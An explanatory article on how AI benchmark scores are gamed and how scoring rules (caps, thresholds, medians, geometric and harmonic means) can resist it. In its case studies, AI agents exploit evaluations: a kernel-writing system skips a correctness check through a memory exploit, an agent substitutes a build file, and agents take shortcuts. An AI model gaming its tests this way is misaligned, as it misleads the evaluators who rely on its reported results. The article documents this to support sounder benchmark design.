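# How AI benchmark scores are gamed and how to design scores that resist it

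## What a benchmark score is and how it can rise without the capability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring a system's results on them. The system is the AI model being tested plus any tools and software used with it. Researchers use the scores to decide whether a new method works, companies quote them when they release a model, and investors and regulators use them as a guide to what the technology can do.

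Benchmarking goes back to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a main funder of early AI research in the United States, whose grantees had promised far more than they delivered. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same concrete problem with the same public data and is scored only on data they have not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace this history and name four parts that such a benchmark still has: a problem, a dataset, a metric and a public leaderboard. They also warn that a score at best measures performance on that problem and dataset. Any larger conclusion, such as "this system is good at science", needs further assumptions, which need their own evidence.

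Gaming is one way the assumptions can fail. It means raising a score, intentionally or not, without improving the capability the score should measure.

### From a prompt to a rank

Take one question from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions with four options each. The harness, which is the software that presents tasks to a model and passes on its answers, wraps the question in a template and sends it off. The model writes a reply. A grader (a program, an AI model or a person) then decides how well the model did the task; here it is usually a short program that searches the reply for a letter and compares it with the key. A match earns 1 and anything else 0. The benchmark's score is the average over all n questions,

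score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

and a leaderboard sorts the systems by it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, went through this pipeline in its newsletter and found room for the number to move at nearly every stage.

A model's score can rise because test questions were in its training data, a fault known as contamination. If a model can work out 120 of a benchmark's 198 answers and has memorised another 30, it scores 76% instead of 61%. The harness also affects the score, especially when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold (the prompts and tools around the agent) changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Whether that counts as a false gain depends on the claim, since a buyer of the whole product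 gets a better system, but a reader who takes the score as a fact about the model is misled.

At the answer stage, an agent with web access may find the original dataset, or a site that hosts part of it, and copy the solution. At the grading stage, if a program accepts the correct letter anywhere in the reply, a reply that discusses all four options by letter always earns credit. Counting the best of several attempts can also inflate the per-task score. A system that guesses blindly among four options is right 25% of the time, but with four independent attempts per question, it gets credit for 68% of the questions.

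A benchmark average depends on which tasks are included and how errors are counted. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. There is no sign that this inflated their scores, but leaving out tasks can do so: a model that solves 350 tasks scores 70.0% out of 500 and 73.4% out of 477. In a test of companies that host models, Epoch AI counted connection errors as failed answers, so a more stable connection would have raised some scores with no change in the model. Epoch AI also ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and settings and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread it also saw when it kept the implementation fixed. With a spread that wide, a developer can outrank a rival just by running the test several times and publishing the best result.

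### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. Each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income, but by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". His later account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The observation was still useful because the worst breakdowns came in the measures that the banks had targeted, even though the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 could have weakened every such relationship.

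Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996) widened Goodhart's remark to "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the audit of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the wording that people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's version is more useful for benchmarks because it concerns a relationship between two quantities. A score is informative as long as it correlates with a capability, so we need to know how optimisation changes that correlation.

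Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that can break the link between a score and the capability it is meant to measure. In *regressional* Goodhart, choosing systems by an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's noise. For example, the top scorer among fifty similar systems is probably good, but luck probably raised its score too.

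*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection for high scores reaches a range where the earlier relationship between score and capability no longer holds. ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, gives each picture a single label, although by one estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, about 20% of the pictures have several plausible ones. Agreement with the assigned label tracks the ability to recognise objects among weak systems, but once systems recognise nearly everything, further agreement comes from guessing which plausible label the annotators chose. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, likens the difference between these two variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

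In *causal* Goodhart, someone intervenes on a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when developers optimise a model against an automatic judge, gives length as an example. Suppose informative answers tend to be both long and good, and the judge has learned to score long answers higher. Selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

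*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. A benchmark's designer wants information, but the model's developer wants a high rank, so the developer trains the model on thousands of imitation questions in the benchmark's exact format. The model itself can also be the second party. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this case out because the models it covered were too weak to manipulate their judge. Epoch AI now lists agents that exploit faulty test environments among the routine problems of running a benchmark.

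### How much of a high score is luck

Regressional Goodhart has the simplest arithmetic, and no benchmark escapes it, since no measure is exact. Write a system's score as S = T + E, where T is its true capability on the benchmark's scale and E is error. Suppose that T varies normally across systems around a mean μ, and that E is normal with mean zero and independent of T. Independence gives

Var(S) = Var(T) + Var(E)

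Cov(T, S) = Cov(T, T + E) = Var(T).

When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line, whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity. Hence

expected T given S = s:  μ + r(s − μ), where r = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

The ratio r is the *reliability* of the score: the share of the variation between scores that reflects real differences between systems.

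GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 questions. At a success rate near 77%, the random choice of questions gives a score a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points. If the systems' true capabilities have a standard deviation of 6 points, then r = 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.8. A system that scores 87 when the average is 77 has an expected true capability of 77 + 0.8 × 10 = 85. The other two points are, on average, luck, so its expected score on a fresh set of questions is 85.

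The lead over a rival shrinks in the same proportion. If the runner-up scored 82, its expected capability is 81, so the five-point gap shrinks to four. Each estimate still has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, so if the two errors are independent, there is roughly an 85% chance that the leader is the better system.

Reliability depends on both the benchmark and the systems being compared. If the systems' true capabilities have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same 198 questions have a reliability of 0.5, and the score of 87 now corresponds to an estimated capability of 82. Using four times as many questions would halve the error and bring the reliability back to 0.8.

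*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it, as the formula above does. The correction narrows the gaps between equally well-tested systems without changing their order. But it depends heavily on the error being normal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error is normal. If the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this the strong regime, in which further optimisation does harm, and distinguishes it from a weak regime, in which further optimisation only stops helping.

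Benchmarks can acquire such a tail through an exploit, a way to get credit from a grader without doing the task. Suppose 99 systems have errors of a few points, and one mediocre system with a true capability of 50 discovers how to get full marks. The formula with r = 0.8 would put that system at about 95. Modest shrinkage can't correct an error that large, so designers also cap extreme results and test their graders for exploits before release.

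### Tuning, exploits and honest mistakes

People who complain about gamed benchmarks tend to conflate three problems that need different remedies: a developer tunes a model to the test, a model finds an exploit by itself, or a metric rewards the wrong thing even though everyone is honest.

Developers can tune for a benchmark by training on look-alike questions or building a special harness for each model, which Epoch AI warns may amount to optimizing for the evaluation itself. A milder form of tuning can happen unintentionally. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it adaptive overfitting. A team repeatedly evaluates on the same benchmark and keeps the settings that score well, so information about the test leaks into its decisions even though it never trains on a test question.

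The best-known check of how much damage this does found less than Goodhart's law might suggest. In 2019, after the field had competed on the ImageNet test set for years, Recht and colleagues built a new one by the original procedure. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking held, and the gap was narrower for newer and more accurate models. If overfitting had built up over the years, the gap should have been wider for those models, so Recht and colleagues blamed small differences in how they had collected the pictures. A drop on fresh tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that a developer tuned a model to the benchmark.

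When an agent uses an exploit, the developer may not know about it. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might look up the published repair and pass the grader's tests. The metric is reasonable and the developer reported the actual result, but the agent gets credit for work it did not do.

A metric can also be wrong with no one at fault. The ImageNet contest counted a prediction as correct if the assigned label was among the model's five guesses, which was sensible because some pictures show several things. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a picture labeled "miniature schnauzer". A model that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full credit, while one that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, though all five of its guesses would be plausible for a dog in a street.

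Testing on new tasks can reveal tuning to the benchmark, and reading the agent's actions can reveal an exploit. Neither helps detect a bad metric, because new tasks scored by the same rule repeat the same mistake. Detecting a bad metric requires evidence from outside the benchmark.

### Predictive validity

The outside evidence is a *criterion*, an outcome of interest measured separately from the score. For a coding benchmark, it might be the share of a system's changes that the maintainers of real projects accept. *Predictive validity* is how well the score predicts the criterion. The idea comes from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language models, along with related requirements such as content validity, meaning that the tasks cover all the important aspects of an ability. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological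 Networks* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for often reading a score naively as performance on the task, an inference for which psychologists would demand a good deal of evidence.

Reliability limits predictive validity. If the error in a score has nothing to do with the criterion C, then

corr(S, C) = √r × corr(T, C).

With r = 0.8 and a correlation of 0.7 between true capability and the criterion, the score can reach only about 0.63.

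A reliable, honestly obtained score may still not be a useful prediction. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) contrasts strong benchmark results with unsuccessful deployments in industry. It suggests that contamination may help explain the difference, as may the fact that benchmarks often do not measure how much the quality of a system's answers varies or how prone the system is to catastrophic errors. Only contamination is a form of gaming, so a benchmark free of it could still be a poor predictor of performance in deployment.

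Protecting a score against gaming can lower its predictive validity, because features that are easy to inflate are often informative when nobody is inflating them. If longer answers tend to be better, a score that ignores length loses information about quality. A pass/fail score removes the incentive to produce extreme results, but it also discards how far each system exceeded the threshold. In the extreme case, giving every system the same score would make gaming impossible, but the score would predict nothing.

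Once developers or models optimize for length, it becomes noise, and a score that ignores it may predict better than one that includes it. The predictive accuracy lost by adding a protection therefore depends on how hard developers or models are optimizing for the score. A designer who measures that loss on results from before the benchmark became a target will tend to overstate it.

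## Choosing between pass/fail and margin-based scores

A benchmark's designer has to decide what the grader records for each task. Suppose the task is to speed up a program that takes 10 seconds, and a system gets it down to 4. A pass/fail grader with a limit of 5 seconds records a 1. A partial-credit grader might record the share of human programmers' solutions that the new version beats, say 0.7. A margin-based grader records how far the result beats a reference. If the reference is the original program, the score could be the speedup, 10 / 4 = 2.5.

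On a benchmark with n tasks, a task scored pass/fail or from 0 to 1 can change the average score by at most 1/n, whereas a task scored by margin can change it by any amount.

### Three margins and their ranges

*Speedup* is the running time of the reference code divided by the running time of the system's code. Fast code that gives wrong answers is easy to write, so benchmarks check correctness first. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) collects 957 real performance problems from scientific Python projects. If a system's code fails the tests, the benchmark sets its speedup to 1, as if the system had undone its changes. The benchmark also computes an *advantage*, which is the system's speedup minus a human expert's speedup on the same workload, so a system that repeats the expert's patch from memory has an advantage of zero.

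*Profit* in a simulated business is the closing balance minus the opening balance. A system that cannot borrow can lose no more than its opening balance, but its gains can compound. Over 100 rounds, a 5% return per round multiplies the opening balance by about 130, while a 4% return multiplies it by about 50, so a small difference in skill can produce a very large difference in profit.

The *relative gap* compares a system's result with a published best result. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, use it to score AI agents on 90 tasks taken from papers in Nature-family journals. The tasks use 81 different primary metrics, so the raw results are not comparable. For each one they compute

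g = d × (m − m\*) / |m\*|,

where m is the agent's result, m\* is the published one, and d is +1 if higher values are better and −1 if lower values are better.

| Score | Formula | Lowest value | Equal to the reference | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup | t\* / t | 0 | 1 | no limit |
| Profit, without borrowing | closing − opening balance | −(opening balance) | no reference; 0 means breaking even | no limit |
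| Relative gap, metric from 0 to 1, higher is better | (m − m\*) / m\* | −1 | 0 | (1 − m\*) / m\* |
| Relative gap, error metric, lower is better | (m\* − m) / m\* | no limit | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows use the same formula, but one has no floor and the other has a low ceiling. If a published classifier has 95% accuracy and a new system has 96%, the relative gap is 0.01. The same improvement measured by error rate, which falls from 5% to 4%, gives a relative gap of 0.20. *NatureBench* counts a gap above 0.1 as surpassing the published result, but no system can achieve that on a 0-to-1 metric where higher is better if the published value is above 0.91.

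The choice of formula also matters for running times. The relative gap between two running times is 1 − 1/speedup, so speedups of 10× and 100× become gaps of 0.90 and 0.99. A 100× speedup counts ten times as much as a 10× speedup in an average of speedups, but only slightly more in an average of relative gaps.

### The case for margins and the case for pass/fail

Margin-based scores help most when systems already pass. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, point to SWE-fficiency, a benchmark on speeding up real software. Claude 4.5 Sonnet writes a correct patch 81% of the time but achieves only 4.1% of the speedup that experts achieved. A benchmark that checked only correctness would make the problem look nearly solved. A margin-based score can also keep rising after a system does well, for example from a 10× speedup to 12×.

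Pass/fail scores can recover some of this if the designer sets a stricter standard for passing. Chambon and colleagues count a solution only if it is correct and ranks within a chosen percentile of human solutions for speed. They trained the model CWM 32B once for correctness alone and once for both correctness and speed. Adding speed to the training raised the share of solutions that were correct and in the faster half from 30.7% to 50.4%, and the share that were correct and in the fastest 30% from 13.7% to 30.9%. The share that were correct at any speed barely changed, so a score based on correctness alone would not have shown the improvement.

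Other people can easily check a pass/fail result by running the tests again, whereas a measured speedup also depends on the machine, the compiler and whatever else is running at the time. Chambon and colleagues report that timing noise on short tests is so large that an earlier dataset, PIE, recorded a 1.91× speedup between identical pieces of code. When they repeatedly timed unchanged programs on their busy training machines, the programs' rank against human solutions moved by 41.2 percentile points on average, so they moved the timing to separate, isolated machines. Noise that large can also push a result across a pass mark, but the error is then at most one task.

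Pass/fail scoring also limits how much a system can gain by cheating on one task, to at most half a percentage point on a 200-task benchmark. But a system with an exploit that works on every task earns full marks under either kind of score.

### When one task decides the average

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave seven systems, each combining a language model with an agent framework, or scaffold, twelve working but deliberately slow C programs to speed up. Hidden tests checked that the faster programs still worked, and an expert examined suspicious results. Cui and colleagues call the result a *verified speedup*. They average these speedups with the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n speedups, which reduces the influence of very large values.

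Even so, one result can decide a comparison without any gaming. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 7.4× in the OpenCode framework and 6.7× in Claude Code. But on one text-processing task, it reached 23.5× in OpenCode and only 1.04× in Claude Code. Without that task, Claude Code leads with an average of 7.9× to OpenCode's 6.7×. Cui and colleagues warn that the figures are snapshots. They ran each system once per task, so the results don't show whether Claude Code would do as poorly on the text-processing task again.

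Dishonest results can be much larger than honest ones. In the first round, a few systems produced speedups that ordinary optimisation could hardly explain, and the audit identified seven cases of exploitation. The raw figures included 107.9×, 110× and 492.8×, while the highest verified speedup in the study was 23.5×. The 110× came from GPT-5.5 in OpenCode, which had substituted a file in the build, and Cui and colleagues discarded that result. They re-evaluated the other six cases with task descriptions that forbade such shortcuts, and the verified speedups were between 1.0× and 13.1×. Replacing an honest 10× with a raw 492.8× in a set of twelve tasks would add 40 to the ordinary average and raise the geometric mean by 38%.

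In one of these cases, the agent studied how the validation program used the code and tuned the code for that use. This is a problem for benchmark designers because good engineers also study how people use a program and tune it accordingly. Cui and colleagues propose counting the speedup only if the method still works after someone replaces the test data with equivalent data. They admit that borderline cases remain and that a single expert judged the suspicious cases.

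The best-known case of inflated speedups comes from *The AI CUDA Engineer* by Lange, Prasad and colleagues, which the Japanese company Sakana AI published on 20 February 2025. The paper describes a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a graphics processor. Sakana AI measured speedups on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks whose reference is standard code from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The company claimed kernels at least as fast as the reference on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those and 1.34× over all 250. For a few operations it claimed 50× or more.

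Within days, outside analysts had tried and failed to confirm the speedups. Sakana AI then said that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The technology site Hackster.io quoted the company's statement on 24 February in an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

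The company's researchers measured the effect of such flaws that September. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a newer version of the system averaged a speedup of 3.13× on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49× when they left out the tasks with known flaws, which included needlessly slow reference code and outputs so small that rounding error could exceed them. Some kernels had achieved fake speedups of 50× to 120×. Because the system had changed, these figures do not show how much of the February claim was false. But a few fake results can greatly inflate an average. Among 200 tasks, four fake speedups of 100× are enough to lift an average of 1.49× above 3×.

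The median is much less sensitive to extreme results, which is one reason the February report's typical figures looked modest compared with its headline figures. The next section covers medians, caps and other ways to handle extreme values.

### Small denominators

A ratio can also be extreme when nobody cheats and the result is ordinary. Suppose a published method has an error of 0.001 on one task and 0.10 on another, and an agent gets 0.05 and 0.15. The agent's error is about 0.05 higher on both tasks, but its relative gap is −49 on the first and −0.5 on the second, so the first task counts nearly a hundred times as much in an average.

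*NatureBench* gave twelve agents four hours per task, without web search, to match or beat the published result by any method they liked. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7, did so on 47.8% of the tasks. Its median gap was −0.007, so on a typical task it was within 1% of the published value, but its mean gap was −4.54 because it fell far short on some tasks.

| Agent's model | Tasks matched or beaten | Median gap | Mean gap |
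|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.8% | −0.007 | −4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.4% | −0.055 | −2.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | −0.061 | −2.02 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 28.9% | −0.121 | −2.94 |

Ranked by the mean, Claude Opus 4.6 would be the best of the twelve, Qwen 3.7 Max third and Claude Opus 4.7 only sixth. Wang and colleagues checked every task with an extreme gap and found no fault in any. They attribute the large negative values to published results close to the best possible, which make the denominator tiny. Under their formula, this can happen when the metric is an error whose best value is zero, but not when it is accuracy, because a nearly perfect published result of 0.99 gives a denominator of 0.99. A metric that can be positive or negative, such as a correlation, is also risky, because a weak published result near zero would make the denominator tiny too.

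The formula can also score a failed run above a poor valid one. *NatureBench* gives a task without a valid result a gap of −1, which is far better than −49. GPT-5.5 had no valid score on 14 tasks, 13 of them because a judge model flagged it for using a shortcut. Its mean gap on the remaining tasks was −3.14, and counting the 14 failures at −1 improved the mean to −2.81. If the mean were the official score, an agent would do better to submit nothing on any task where it was likely to get a gap below −1.

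Large positive gaps can also be misleading. Some of the published methods were designed to do well on several metrics, but the benchmark scores only one. An agent can beat the published value on that metric by ignoring the others, in which case the margin overstates how much better its method is. Wang and colleagues therefore rank agents by the share of tasks on which they match or surpass the published result, and report the mean only for completeness.

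### Running up the lead on easy tasks

Some programs are easy to speed up because the original code is badly written, and others leave little room for improvement. With an ordinary average of speedups, going from 10× to 20× on an easy program adds ten times as much to the score as going from 1× to 2× on a hard one. The geometric mean counts the two doublings equally, but a system can still gain more by continuing to work on easy programs if another doubling takes less effort there. Under pass/fail scoring, once a system has passed an easy task, improving its result on that task doesn't raise its score.

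Sehgal and colleagues saw the effect when they ranked seven combinations of model and agent framework on a subset of 108 problems, both by speedup and by advantage over the human expert. Claude 4.0 Sonnet in the OpenHands framework came first by advantage but sixth by speedup, at 1.05×. The same model in Terminus 2 had the highest speedup, at 1.10×, but came fourth by advantage. They attribute the disagreement to large gains on certain easier tasks. An expert usually achieves a large speedup on those tasks too, so subtracting the expert's result removes much of the distortion, though not all of it, since the difference between two large ratios can itself be large.

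A system can also get a high average by having no valid result on tasks where no system gains much. In PERFOPT-Bench, GLM-5.1 had the highest geometric mean of the seven systems, 9.9×, though it was not the best on any task. It had valid results on only ten of the twelve tasks, so Cui and colleagues caution against comparing its average with the others. The best speedups by any system on the two missing tasks were 1.3× and 2.3×, the lowest of the twelve. GPT-5.5, which ran in the same framework, averaged 9.2× over eleven tasks, including those two. On the nine tasks where both systems had valid results, GPT-5.5 averaged 13.7× and GLM-5.1 averaged 9.8×.

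### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide what a better result is worth to whoever will use the score. If a software repair either works or doesn't, record pass or fail. If halving the running time halves the electricity bill, a margin is closer to what the user cares about. Use graded marks when a task has parts that are useful separately.

2. Try the tasks on a few systems of clearly different strength. If their pass rates differ, pass/fail may be all you need. If they all pass, try a stricter pass mark before turning to margins, as Chambon and colleagues did with their speed percentiles.

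3. If you still want a margin, work out its lowest and highest possible values for each task, and what a mediocre result would score. Change the metric or the formula wherever the reference is close to zero. Make sure that a failed run can't score better than a poor but honest one.

4. Test the reference. Slow reference code inflates every speedup, and a misreported published result shifts every gap. Wang and colleagues gave two agents the original papers and asked them to reproduce the methods. On the 16 tasks where both succeeded, the median gap was −0.0026, so those references look sound. That leaves most of the 90 tasks without the same confirmation.

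5. Time the reference code against itself, several times, on the machines that the benchmark will use. The true speedup is 1, so any other value is noise, and a lead smaller than that noise means nothing.

6. Store the raw measurement for every task, even if the official score is pass/fail. Anyone can turn running times into passes later, but nobody can recover running times from passes.

The next step is to put the results in a table with one row per task and one column per system, and to check it for the signs below before publishing an average. Each sign is a reason to read the logs, but an extreme value alone doesn't justify deleting a task. The audit of PERFOPT-Bench found exploits behind its extreme results, whereas the audit of NatureBench found that the tasks were sound and the average was unsuitable.

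| Warning sign | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is far from the median | A few extreme tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 in *NatureBench*: −4.54 and −0.007 |
| Two systems change places when you leave out one task | That task decides the comparison | Claude Opus 4.7 in two frameworks in PERFOPT-Bench |
| One result is many times larger than any verified one | An exploit or a measurement error | A raw speedup of 492.8× in PERFOPT-Bench |
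| Ordinary results have huge negative values on particular tasks | A reference close to zero | Error metrics scored by relative gap |
| Counting failed runs raises a system's average | A failure scores better than a poor result | GPT-5.5 in *NatureBench* |
| A system has the highest average but wins no task | Missing results on tasks with little to gain | GLM-5.1 in PERFOPT-Bench |
| The ranking changes when you subtract an expert's result | Large leads on easy tasks | Claude 4.0 Sonnet as tested by Sehgal and colleagues |

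## Limiting extreme results with caps, thresholds and robust averages

A designer who wants to keep a margin-based score can limit how much any single result counts. They can shrink extreme results before averaging, or use an average that is less sensitive to them than the arithmetic mean.

Suppose three systems speed up programs on five tasks:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
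|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2× | 2× | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| B | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× | 100× |
| C | 4× | 4× | 4× | 1× | 1× |

Suppose A doubles the speed of all five programs. B speeds up none of them but finds an exploit that registers as a 100-fold speedup on the last one. C makes three programs four times as fast and leaves two unchanged. Their arithmetic mean speedups are 2.0, 20.8 and 2.8, so a single exploit puts B far ahead.

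### Limiting each result

A *hard cap* of c replaces each speedup s with min(s, c). Developers gain nothing by pushing a result past c, so they do better to work on tasks still below it. An exploit on a task whose honest speedup would have been 1 can raise the average over n tasks by at most (c − 1)/n.

With a cap of 3, the averages are 2.0 for A, 1.4 for B and 2.2 for C, so C wins. With a cap of 2, they are 2.0, 1.2 and 1.6, so A wins. For a cap c between 2 and 4, C's average is (3c + 2)/5, which passes A's at c = 2.67. Above 4, C's average stays at 2.8, while B's average of (4 + c)/5 keeps rising and overtakes it at c = 10. So A leads with a cap below 2.67, C leads with a cap between 2.67 and 10, and B leads with any higher cap. A cap also can't separate systems whose results all exceed it.

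A *threshold score* records 1 if s is at least t and 0 otherwise. With t = 2, A passes all the tasks, B 20% and C 60%. With t = 3, A passes none, and B moves ahead of it because of one exploit. An exploit earns at most one pass, but developers have an incentive to push results just over the threshold, and nothing else they achieve counts towards the score.

Scoring with a *logarithm*, log₂ s, gives one point per doubling, so a 2× speedup earns 1 point, 4× earns 2 and 100× earns 6.64. The score has no ceiling, though, and B still wins with an average of 1.33 points to C's 1.20 and A's 1.00. The logarithm only makes winning by exploit harder, since B needs a fake speedup above 64× to beat C, whereas 10× would be enough under the arithmetic mean. The audit of PERFOPT-Bench found a raw speedup of 492.8×, so requiring more than 64× offers little protection.

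A *sigmoid* is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. One that suits speedups is

score = sᵏ / (sᵏ + mᵏ),

which has its S shape when plotted against the logarithm of s. A speedup of m earns half a point, and no speedup earns more than one. With m = 2 and k = 1, A averages 0.50, B 0.46 and C 0.53. Improvements always earn something, though less and less at the top, so the curve avoids the sudden stop of a hard cap. The designer has to choose two numbers, however, and both matter. If m is 4, B's 0.35 beats A's 0.33, because the exploit earns nearly a full point while each honest doubling earns a third. A large k turns the curve into a threshold at m. Readers also can't translate a score of 0.53 into time saved.

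### Averages that react less to extremes

The *median* is the middle result after sorting, which is 2 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. B's exploit doesn't affect its median, no matter how large the exploit is. But C's median would still be 4 if its two unimproved programs had become a hundred times slower, so a developer who cares only about the median can neglect nearly half the tasks.

The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. With five results, a quarter rounds down to one, so this is the average of the middle three, which is 2 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* as a compromise between the mean and the median. It uses more of the results than the median does, but it takes fewer extreme results to distort it. If B's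 exploit worked on two tasks, B's interquartile mean would jump from 1 to 34. The median would stay at 1 until the exploit worked on three tasks, then jump to 100. With each result capped at 3, B's average would rise gradually, to 1.8 with two exploited tasks and 2.2 with three.

The *geometric mean*, which PERFOPT-Bench uses, equals 2 raised to the power of the average log₂ s. It gives 2.0 for A, 2.51 for B and 2.30 for C, so it ranks the systems as the logarithm does, with B first. Unlike the other averages, it rises by the same factor for every system if the reference code for a task is twice as slow as it should be, so their order doesn't change. However, a single zero makes the average zero, so designers have to decide how to score a failed run.

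The *harmonic mean* is n divided by the sum of 1/s over the tasks. It gives 2.0 for A, 1.25 for B and 1.82 for C. It equals the speedup of the whole batch when the programs all originally took the same time to run. If the five programs originally took 10 seconds each, B needs 40.1 seconds to run them all, and 50/40.1 = 1.25. An infinitely fast fifth program would still leave B at 1.25, because the other four take 40 seconds.

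The harmonic mean gives developers a reason to fix their slowest results, but a single bad result can lower it sharply. If one of A's programs became ten times slower instead of twice as fast, A's harmonic mean would fall from 2.0 to 0.42. The geometric mean would fall to 1.10 and the arithmetic mean to 1.62.

| Rule | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.0 | 20.8 | 2.8 | B |
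| Mean with a cap of 3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | C |
| Mean with a cap of 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | A |
| Share of tasks at 2× or more | 100% | 20% | 60% | A |
| Share of tasks at 3× or more | 0% | 20% | 60% | C |
| Mean of log₂ s | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.20 | B |
| Sigmoid, m = 2, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.53 | C |
| Median | 2 | 1 | 4 | C |
| Interquartile mean | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
| Geometric mean | 2.0 | 2.51 | 2.30 | B |
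| Harmonic mean | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.82 | A |

A and C are both honest, so robustness alone doesn't determine which should score higher, and the designer has to decide based on the purpose of the score. Someone who runs all five programs every night saves more time with A, while someone who needs a program to be at least three times as fast before it is usable gets more from C.

Benchmarks often combine these tools. AI GameStore, a benchmark of computer games, sets the median human's result on each game to 100, limits every result to between 1 and 10,000, and takes the geometric mean (Han, Hu and colleagues, *VISTA*, 2026). On the ten games used in *VISTA*, a system that matched the median human on every game would score 100. If it used an exploit to reach the upper limit on one game, it would score 158. If it instead scored zero on one game, its overall score would be 63, but without the lower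 limit it would be zero.

### GSO's harmonic mean and expert target

Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *GSO*, had to handle extreme speedups within a task as well as between tasks. Their benchmark has 102 software optimisation tasks from 10 codebases, and each task comes with performance tests and an expert developer's solution. Earlier work had averaged the speedups on a task's tests with the geometric mean. Shetty and colleagues object that speedups of 0.1 and 1,000 on two tests have a geometric mean of 10, although the code has become ten times slower on the first test. The harmonic mean of the same two speedups is 0.2. The team saw agents make such lopsided changes, for example by adding a fast path for particular inputs.

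GSO therefore compares the agent's code with the expert's by a harmonic mean:

S = n / (a₁/e₁ + a₂/e₂ + … + aₙ/eₙ),

where aᵢ and eᵢ are the running times of the agent's and the expert's code on test i. The agent passes the task if its code is correct and S is at least 0.95. The benchmark's score is the share of tasks passed, so a huge speedup on one task counts no more than an adequate one.

The harmonic mean doesn't completely stop one test from making up for others. On a task with five tests, an agent passes if its times relative to the expert's add up to no more than 5/0.95 = 5.26. An agent that matches the expert on four tests can therefore be up to 26% slower on the fifth and still pass. An agent that uses an exploit to bring its time on one test close to zero can be up to about 32% slower on all the others. To prevent this, a designer would have to require a minimum result on every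 test.

Comparing the agent's code with an expert's also makes the score less dependent on the machine. Raw speedups varied a lot between machines, but Shetty and colleagues found that the pass rate was stable as long as each task had enough computing resources.

They also varied the threshold. When any correct solution passed, Claude 4.0 passed 70% of the tasks and o4-mini 45%. At the official threshold of 0.95, every model they tested passed fewer than 5% of the 102 tasks, which is at most five, so the comparison between those models rested on very few successes. The strongest models stayed ahead across the range, so the choice of threshold did not decide the leader, unlike in the comparison of A and C. Shetty and colleagues keep raw speedups as a secondary measure to show when a system outperforms the expert.

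### What Atari scores taught

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, had run into the same difficulties with old Atari video games. Points in one game are not comparable with points in another, so they converted them into a *human-normalised score*:

x = (system's points − random player's points) / (human's points − random player's points).

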